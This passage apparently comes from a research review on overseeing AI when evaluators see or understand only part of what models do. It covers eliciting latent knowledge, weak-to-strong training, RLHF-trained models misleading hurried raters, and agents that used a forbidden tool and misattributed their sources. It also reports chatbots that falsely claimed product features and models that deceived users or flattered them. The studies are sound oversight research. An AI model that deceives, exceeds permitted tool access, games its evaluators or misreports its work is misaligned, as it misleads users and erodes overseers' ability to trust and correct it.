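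A more practical option is to build the human's belief into the learning algorithm, so that it treats each choice as a comparison of what the human thought had happened on each side. This works only if the choices contain enough information, as they do in the NumPy example. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices reveal only an average of the values of those two cases. An algorithm could match every choice and still assign value to suppressing errors in itself.

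The researchers tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. It produced the right policy in three, though they attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth, which used the same numbers as the table above, the agent still hid its errors.

The correction also requires a probability for every course of events behind every log, which nobody could write down for a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. In each episode, every feature has a true strength and a strength that the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The algorithm estimates those weights from the ratings and applies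 them to the true strengths. If an evaluator approves of a hovering hand because they think it is grasping the ball, the algorithm gives grasping a positive weight and rewards real grasps.

The designers can use this method without knowing the weights, but they must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in an episode, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The examples must also be varied enough to determine the weights, or at least the value of every possible episode. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a rater who evaluates code and misses a security vulnerability in the only sample that has one. The ratings then don't show how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and the algorithm might even infer a reward for them. Adding a sample in which the rater notices a vulnerability solves the problem. Suppose the rater gives 1 point to the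 sample with the missed vulnerability and −4 to an otherwise identical sample with an obvious one. The algorithm can then infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and correct the first rating to −4.

The weak point is that someone must already know about the vulnerability the rater missed. Designers who knew about it could often just tell the rater. Lang and Forré hope to get the information from a highly capable AI model, whose internal representations would stand in for the true features. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. It might be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They describe matching the evaluator's beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test it.

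Their simplest suggestion, for cases where the human lacks information but not expertise, is to train the reward model on only what the human saw and then let it score complete records. In the standard set-up, the reward model learns from complete records paired with human judgments of partial ones, so it can learn to reward hidden errors directly. Another approach is to have the policy report what happened out of sight. Getting it to report truthfully is the problem behind a well-known thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

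### Language-model agents judged by their results

Agents based on language models often take many steps before giving a final answer, and an evaluator may see only the answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such an evaluator misses by taking correct runs from a simulated customer support desk and inserting a fault into one step. A language model then judged the runs from the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text as in the matching correct runs and could not tell them apart. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

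An evaluator like this gives careful and careless work the same average score because, as with the robot hand, a limited view alone favors neither. The honest policy scores lower when hidden misconduct also improves the visible result.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested a case in which the evaluator sees only part of what a model does. They trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching the web. The models could also use a tool called Insider Lookup, which returned the correct answer, but its documentation said that only analysts and internal review staff could use it. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. Afterwards they used it on 99.7% to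 100%, and almost never answered a question correctly without it.

The honest policy was probably at a large disadvantage in this experiment. When the researchers trained agents with a monitor that read the whole record and penalised misconduct, the agents stopped using the tool and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly. A policy that copied the tool's answers could get nearly all of them right, giving it an advantage of more than half a point per question. But the researchers had planted an unusually good shortcut, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how large it would be in ordinary training.

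The agents also had to state their sources. In 5% to 15% of cases, they used the forbidden tool and attributed the answer to an ordinary search. Li and colleagues interpret this as hiding the misconduct from the rater. But the reward did not depend on the stated source, so concealment did not increase it, and in most cases the agents disclosed that they had used the tool. A fixed habit of calling the tool on every question was enough to get the extra reward.

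In a role-playing task from the paper, an agent had a private record of its past misconduct and had to answer a user who asked about the consequences. After training, the three models deceived the user in 93%, 77% and 31% of cases. The largest model's rate fell from 69% to 31%. These results do not match the paper's claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks. The reward model in this task received the full record, including the agent's reasoning, so any mistakes it made came from poor judgment, not a limited view.

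Showing an evaluator more of the record can help a lot. When Mohammadi gave the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it flagged faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than correct ones. When he also told it to check each step, it flagged every faulty run and no correct ones. But these were single faults in a simple simulated environment, and an agent's own transcript can leave out important events. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to identify reward hacking from the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome, without records from the computer that ran the task. Over 40 transcripts, it was right in only 36% of trials, which is worse than guessing. It flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs but only 35% of the real cases of reward hacking, so it would penalise an honest agent more often than a cheating one.

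## Training a model to report the truth with labels that contain mistakes

When evaluators cannot see what happened, developers could train the model to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined this idea through a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond. It argued that mistakes in people's labels would favour a model that predicts what people believe over one that reports what it knows. Later experiments tested the related question of which mistakes language models copy from their training labels.

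### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The diamond sits in a vault full of machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI runs it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some sequences stop a thief, but the footage looks just as good for others that let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

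The predictor must have information about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera would show. To extract this information, the designers add a component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers, but they would often be wrong about sophisticated tampering, so they label only situations they can follow, such as those in which a much weaker AI runs the vault. The designers hope the reporter will then answer truthfully about situations people can't follow.

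Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A truthful reporter translates the predictor's information into the terms of the question. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, this reporter checks the points above the pedestal for a diamond. A human-predicting reporter uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Christiano and his co-authors call these the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".

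A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the answers of the truthful reporter and the human-predicting reporter. If the diamond is on the pedestal and the footage shows it, both say it is there. If the diamond is not on the pedestal but the footage shows it there, the truthful reporter says it is missing and the human-predicting reporter still says it is there. Designers who ended up with the human-predicting reporter would again be rewarding the vault's AI for fooling the camera.

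### What a wrong label does to each reporter

Suppose people label 10,000 answers and get 100 wrong. In 60 of these cases, a reflection in the footage makes everyone think the diamond has gone. In the other 40, the labeller pressed the wrong key. A truthful reporter disagrees with all 100 wrong labels. A human-predicting reporter reproduces the 60 mistakes about the reflection and disagrees only with the 40 slips, which nothing in the footage could have predicted. If each match earns 1 point, its reward advantage is

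(9,960 − 9,900) / 10,000 = 0.006.

Every wrong label lowers the score of a model that reports the truth, but a model that predicts the labels loses score only on the errors it can't predict. This is why Christiano and colleagues wrote that avoiding the problem through the labels alone would in some sense require "zero systematic error".

Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would only score equally well, as in Cotra's argument, so some other feature of the training would determine which one the model learns.

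### What careful labelling can repair

If training rewards an exact match with the labeller's answer, the truthful reporter also loses points wherever that answer was arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative. They would also train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, so that people withhold judgment on doubtful cases. This could greatly reduce the number of labels, which is acceptable if enough reliable ones remain.

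A few mistakes may be tolerable if training also penalises something the human-predicting reporter needs more of, such as computation. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong in a predictable way, C_h and C_t the computation used by the human-predicting and truthful reporters, and λ the penalty per unit of computation. The truthful reporter does better overall when

λ(C_h − C_t) > e.

In the example above, the difference in computation would have to be worth more than 0.006 points per question. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable with realistic levels of care. A higher error rate would be acceptable if the truthful reporter can learn from less data. If it needs only 10,000 examples, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be enough. Designers could also search for the few examples that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations,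 then relabel or discard them.

Better-informed labellers can correct mistakes that even careful observers would make. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. The truthful reporter matches the operator's label, but a reporter that predicts the observer's conclusion would wrongly report that nothing happened.

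However, a reporter could predict what a very thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses would say. Its answers would match the operator's labels but still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands. AI assistants would help the labellers understand more, but Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that the predictor would learn things even the assisted labellers had missed. Cotra's chain of increasingly wise judges has the same limit.

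### The cost of simulating a person

A penalty on computation might favour the truthful reporter, because predicting a person's answer can take a lot of computation. Even for a single question, the human-predicting reporter has to reconstruct how a person would reason from the footage to a belief about the diamond, while the truthful reporter can reuse results the predictor has already computed.

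However, translation may take more computation as the predictor becomes more complex, while simulating a person takes the same amount. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 units of computation. Translating from a small predictor might take 10 units, so the penalty on computation would favour the truthful reporter. With a predictor of 10 trillion internal variables, answering a question about the diamond might require combining a huge number of them. If that took 100,000 units, the same penalty would favour predicting what the person would say.

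Harder training questions could restore the truthful reporter's advantage, because simulating the person's reasoning would take more computation. But people are more likely to mislabel hard questions, unless whoever set up the scene supplies the answer. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising than the proposals they had examined earlier, but did not settle whether a suitable set of questions exists.

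"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its calculations. A truthful reporter could answer as soon as the predictor had calculated that the diamond was gone, whereas a reporter that predicts what people will believe would normally have to wait for the footage. In the paper's counterexample, a competent thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal. The predictor can then calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can calculate whether the diamond will be safe, so the penalty favours the reporter that predicts people's beliefs.

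Simulating a person could also be easy for the reporter if the predictor already contains a good model of people. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse such a model when designers train the predictor and reporter together. This matters for language models because they learn a great deal about what people believe from text written by people.

These counterexamples show how each method could fail but don't measure how often it would. The three researchers were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. In practice, they would train several different reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

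### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In the first large experiment on this problem, OpenAI researchers had a small model supervise a large one (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). The small model stood in for people, and the large one for an AI that knows more than they do. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the large model was trained with up to about 10 million times as much computation as the small one.

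The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. To estimate the best performance they could expect from the student, called the ceiling, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They trained the student to match the supervisor's labels directly, without reinforcement learning, so it could beat the supervisor only by departing from those labels.

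Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5 if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Results varied widely by task.

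| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a simple change to training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
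| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

The preference task matters most for training on human feedback, because it is the task a reward model performs, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly for models much more capable than people. They could not explain why the results were so much better on the language tasks.

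To reduce copying, the confidence method trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own best guess, even when the two disagree. For the largest students, the guess received up to 75% of the weight. The method can help only if the student's guesses are often better than the labels, and it worked less well when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

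### Which mistakes the student copied

To measure copying, the researchers counted how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the student also gives, and m the share of its mistakes that the student copies. Then

agreement = a·c + (1 − a)·m

student's accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − m).

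Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student repeats 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 60% of its mistakes. The student agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of questions and is right on 78.5%, so it is more accurate than the supervisor even though it copies most of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with the supervisor on only 70% of questions.

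With ordinary training, the students' agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its mistakes. They copied more as training continued. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels.

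Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that large models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. This is encouraging for honest training, but the supervisor made these mistakes because it lacked ability, and a large model has little reason to have learned what a small model gets wrong. It may copy human evaluators' mistakes more easily, because its training data includes a great deal about what people believe.

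The researchers therefore tested other kinds of mistakes. In one experiment, both models were simple classifiers built on the same list of features, which a language model had extracted from science questions. The supervisor used only part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead made the labels equally inaccurate by flipping correct ones at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

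They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. For example, if a supervisor is right 80% of the time and 10% of its answers are then flipped, the labels are 74% accurate. A student that behaved as in the experiment would get back to about 80%, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

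On the language tasks, the researchers compared sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. They put the errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples that were hardest or easiest for a well-trained large model. The results varied greatly with the pattern. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random errors, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

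The most extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The confidence method, which had reached about 0.8, averaged 0.046.

A student model that copied a mistake could still contain information about the right answer. Burns and colleagues trained large student models on a weak model's labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the students' internal activations. The classifier was right 78% of the time, clearly more often than the students' own answers, while the same kind of classifier was right 72% of the time on models without that training. Extracting the information this way still required correct labels, which the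 designers in the vault example lack.

### Correcting a supervisor's mistakes

Recent theory helps explain why error rates alone predict so little. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn linearly and measure errors as squared distances. In their simplest case,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent,

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Such figures could arise if the supervisors' error had components of 1 and 4 and A were 2. The student does well if it cannot represent the larger component and badly if it can.

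They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show which supervisor to trust, because two situations can look identical in the data but require opposite choices. A limited number of correct labels can settle which choice is right. The number needed depends on what remains unresolved between the supervisors, not on the full complexity of the student.

On this account, a more capable student should often copy more mistakes, because it can represent more of them. Burns and colleagues found the opposite with their largest models. Limited training may explain this, because a large model can already recognise many right answers from its earlier training but takes longer to learn a small model's mistakes. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training to make the large model copy the small model's labels perfectly, including the mistakes. *The Capabilities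 and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that strong models should not be trained too much on weak labels.

To correct a mistake in its labels, a model also needs data that contradicts the mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent theory as showing that student models inherit their supervisors' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible. Correction is harder when the supervisor and the unlabelled examples share a bias, such as an accidental link between the answer and a demographic group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when learning fails in this case and proposes a remedy.

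Much better results are possible on particular datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines this with the strong model's own prediction, so that the student does not have to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 90% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor errs on 40% of such examples, A still has an 86% chance of being better. If it errs on only 5%, the chance falls to 32%.

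The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and receive scores based on correct labels, which developers would lack when supervising a model that knows more than they do. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-estimating method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

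### Removing the labels

Developers could avoid copying people's mistakes by not using human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on labels it generates itself, chosen to fit together as a single concept. The researchers used this approach to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained on production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

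The weakness is that a set of labels can also fit together because it matches what a particular person believes, whether or not that is true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In each pair, they picked a solution at random and added a character who agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense by less than 2.

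Another experiment used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt was about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Without correct labels, developers would have no direct way to notice such a failure.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the original hope for the vault, that training on easy questions would carry over to hard ones. They trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations using simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on easy questions can therefore carry over surprisingly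 far, but none of the methods they tested was reliable across their datasets.

### Which errors are easy to learn

In these experiments, students easily learned mistakes that followed a feature they already detected, such as the length of a prompt or an opinion stated in it. They had more trouble with mistakes caused by a small model's limited ability, and they could not learn random ones. Popular human misconceptions are probably among the easier mistakes to learn. They appear many times in a language model's training text, often with the reasons people give for them, so the false answer may be as readily available to the model as the true one. A quirk specific to one rater would be much harder to learn unless something in the prompt identified the rater.

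Reinforcement learning adds another condition. It does not show the model the evaluator's preferred answer, so the model has to produce a wrongly rewarded answer before training can reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi therefore call an error exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough. They also show that random errors shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad answers. If an evaluator wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the difference falls to 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.7 of its proper size, but it still favours the good answers.

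The easiest mistakes to copy did not require a model of the supervisor. A student could match the labels through a fixed habit, either reversing its answers on long prompts or repeating the opinion it had just read. Predicting the supervisor would be more useful where no such cue signals the mistake, but those mistakes are also the slowest to learn. Training on flawed labels is therefore likely to produce fixed habits well before anything as elaborate as the human-predicting reporter, unless the model already has a good model of its evaluators from earlier training.

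## Evaluators with too little time to check answers and code

Evaluators may have all the relevant information but too little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that standard training on human feedback (RLHF) made language models better at convincing hurried raters without making the models right more often. A later critique found that the reward model in some of these experiments was not given the text it needed, and that supplying the text reversed one of the results.

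### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of the passage in that time.

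In the other task, a model wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on test cases of their own. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

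These raters only measured the result of training. During training, the reward came from automatic stand-ins. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments, and a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. A pilot study had found that raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

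### More approval without more right answers

True correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
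| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

These figures give a rough idea of what a right answer was worth. If half the answers are right and raters have an error rate of e, then

share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − 2e.

About half the answers on passages were right. Raters therefore accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the AI model was trained with the task-specific reward model, but accepted wrong answers about 17 points more often afterwards. With the general reward model, the margin in favour of right answers shrank from 18 points to 4. For the programs, raters' approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points. If the programs were right as often as before, nearly all the additional approvals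 were of wrong programs.

The raters tried at least as hard when they evaluated the trained model. On passages, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented.

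They also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. For questions about passages, the reward ignored the quality of the explanation, so the arguments were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". This suggests that correct answers received little approval without a persuasive argument. The result is only a rough guide to how an honest policy would score, because an honest policy could also learn to explain its answers well.

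### How the trained models won approval

Even before training, the models invented evidence about the passages, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations full of precise statistics. They also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, the models' arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but afterwards they were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler.

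The trained models' wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which were usually simple. Wrong programs written before training typically failed a rater's first test, but those written after training could pass all of the rater's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for raters to find the mistake. The trained models also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

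A fully correct program also passes the two easiest tests, so this reward never penalised a correct solution. An honest model could lose reward only on problems it couldn't solve. Even on those, adding a warning to its best attempt wouldn't reduce its reward, because the warning doesn't affect the tests. A human rater who saw the warning would probably mark the program down.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that raters' tests resemble the two easiest ones, so a model with a fixed habit of writing code that handles simple inputs would pass both without predicting what raters will test.

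### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found two problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). Both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the start of each passage because of a 482-token limit. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

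Chandna and colleagues used the original code and the general reward model and reproduced the main pattern in training, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B on 88.5% of questions. Always choosing B and arguing plausibly for it is also a fixed habit.

In a follow-up experiment, both the policy and the reward model received the full passage. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, and the model was also made to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

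To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but removed the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passage clearly made a large difference. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the reward hacking. This undercuts their statement that the missing passage was entirely responsible. A model could also still become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, which was the original concern. They could not check this because they did not repeat the human study.

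They did not retrain the other two models either. The task-specific reward model was missing the same text, so its result is equally doubtful. For the programs, they found that a 384-token limit cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and also applied to the model's output. They suggest that this encouraged dense code, which is plausible but does not explain why wrong programs passed more of the raters' tests. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests explains that better, so the programming result is the strongest of the three.

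According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said the limits were deliberate because real evaluators also work with limited information. Their first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, including a tool that checked quotations, and that the original paper never explained the choice. An appendix to that paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but does not discuss the omission.

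### Hurried people and missing text

Hurried raters and a reward model without the passage can both reward a persuasive wrong answer. But the hurried raters were right 57–59% of the time before training, so right answers still earned more approval than wrong ones, and training on their ratings would have favoured correct answers somewhat. The faulty set-up gave correct answers almost no advantage, because a reward model without the passage scores them higher only if they happen to come with better arguments.

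Because the text was missing, this policy could not have known the right answer in most cases, unlike the model in Cotra's argument. It could still have been honest about its evidence, but declining to invent quotations would have lost it reward. The experiment on passages is therefore better evidence about bluffing than about concealing known facts.

The remedies also differ. Engineers can restore missing text once they notice the fault, though this takes more computation. Giving raters another hour costs much more, and developers would have to pay for it with every answer. A developer who sees only rising approval cannot tell which problem is present, or whether there is one. Carefully checking a sample of outputs without a time limit would show whether correctness was rising too.

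### A judge with too little skill

A more recent experiment produced reward hacking with a judge that read each question and solution in full but lacked skill. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve only about 67% of such problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

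The policy's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while its reward continued to rise. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to correctness. Averaging eight verdicts for each reward did not remove the judge's consistent mistakes. Training on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy. Training with the weak judge therefore helped only at first, then did harm, and developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

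Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to training on true answers, and stayed near its peak for much longer. This is a working version, at least for mathematics, of the debate method that Cotra could not find in 2022. The critic needed a limit of up to 150 words. Without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments.

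### Rating advice after its consequences

Extra time and skill don't help if the evidence that would correct a rating appears only after the rater has given it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot saw a table of product features, while the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper and gave feedback either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

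The researchers scored each outcome as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on price. A small model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice led to an average outcome of −0.71. Training on delayed feedback gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and an average outcome of +0.18.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines what a chatbot learned from immediate feedback. After this training, the share of cases in which the chatbot claimed that a product had the requested feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table didn't specify. Estimates of the model's beliefs, based on the probabilities it gave to different answers, suggest that it had mainly become less inclined to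 report the facts, rather than confused about them.

This is closer to the case Cotra described than the experiment on passages is, because the chatbot had the facts and misreported them. But the chatbot did not need to predict individual shoppers. It could always claim that a product has whatever feature the shopper wants, which works on anyone who can't check before giving a rating.

Liang and colleagues also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one.

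| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If the chatbot trained on delayed feedback stands in for an honest policy, the misleading chatbot scored 0.05 points higher than the honest one when people rated immediately and 1.06 points lower when they knew the outcome. Delayed judgment therefore removed the penalty on honesty and gave the more truthful chatbot a large advantage. However, with 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The misleading chatbot was also trained on feedback from simulated shoppers, and real shoppers' immediate ratings might not have made it as misleading.

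Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. The simulation predicts how well a product will work without using the chatbot's claims, so exaggeration cannot improve the predicted result. Even when the chatbot's underlying model ran the simulation, the average outcome was +0.12. A policy could still exploit the simulator's predictable mistakes, for example by recommending products the simulator overrates.

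Delayed judgment also misses whatever happens after the rating. In the paper's theory, an evaluator who sees N steps of consequences can misjudge the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the total value can vary by 10 points. The possible error is 3.1 points after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. Cotra's example of a supply chain that fails years later would escape a short delay. In the human study, people who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so their second ratings could not penalise a chatbot for wrongly talking them out of a good product.

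Evidence from everyday use is still limited. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their own chatbot conversations for two weeks, then rate them again after a related event such as a booking. When participants changed their trust rating for an answer, they mostly lowered it (p = 0.045). They attributed the changes to checking other sources or reconsidering their options, not just to the passage of time. Participants rated only 71 of the 182 conversations a second time, so a developer relying on this kind of delayed feedback would lack it for most conversations.

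## Users who reward flattery: the GPT-4o update and experiments with simulated users

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as soon as they have read it. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train an update of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Experiments with simulated users have since tested whether a model can earn even more reward by working out which users to flatter.

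### Thumbs-up clicks as a reward

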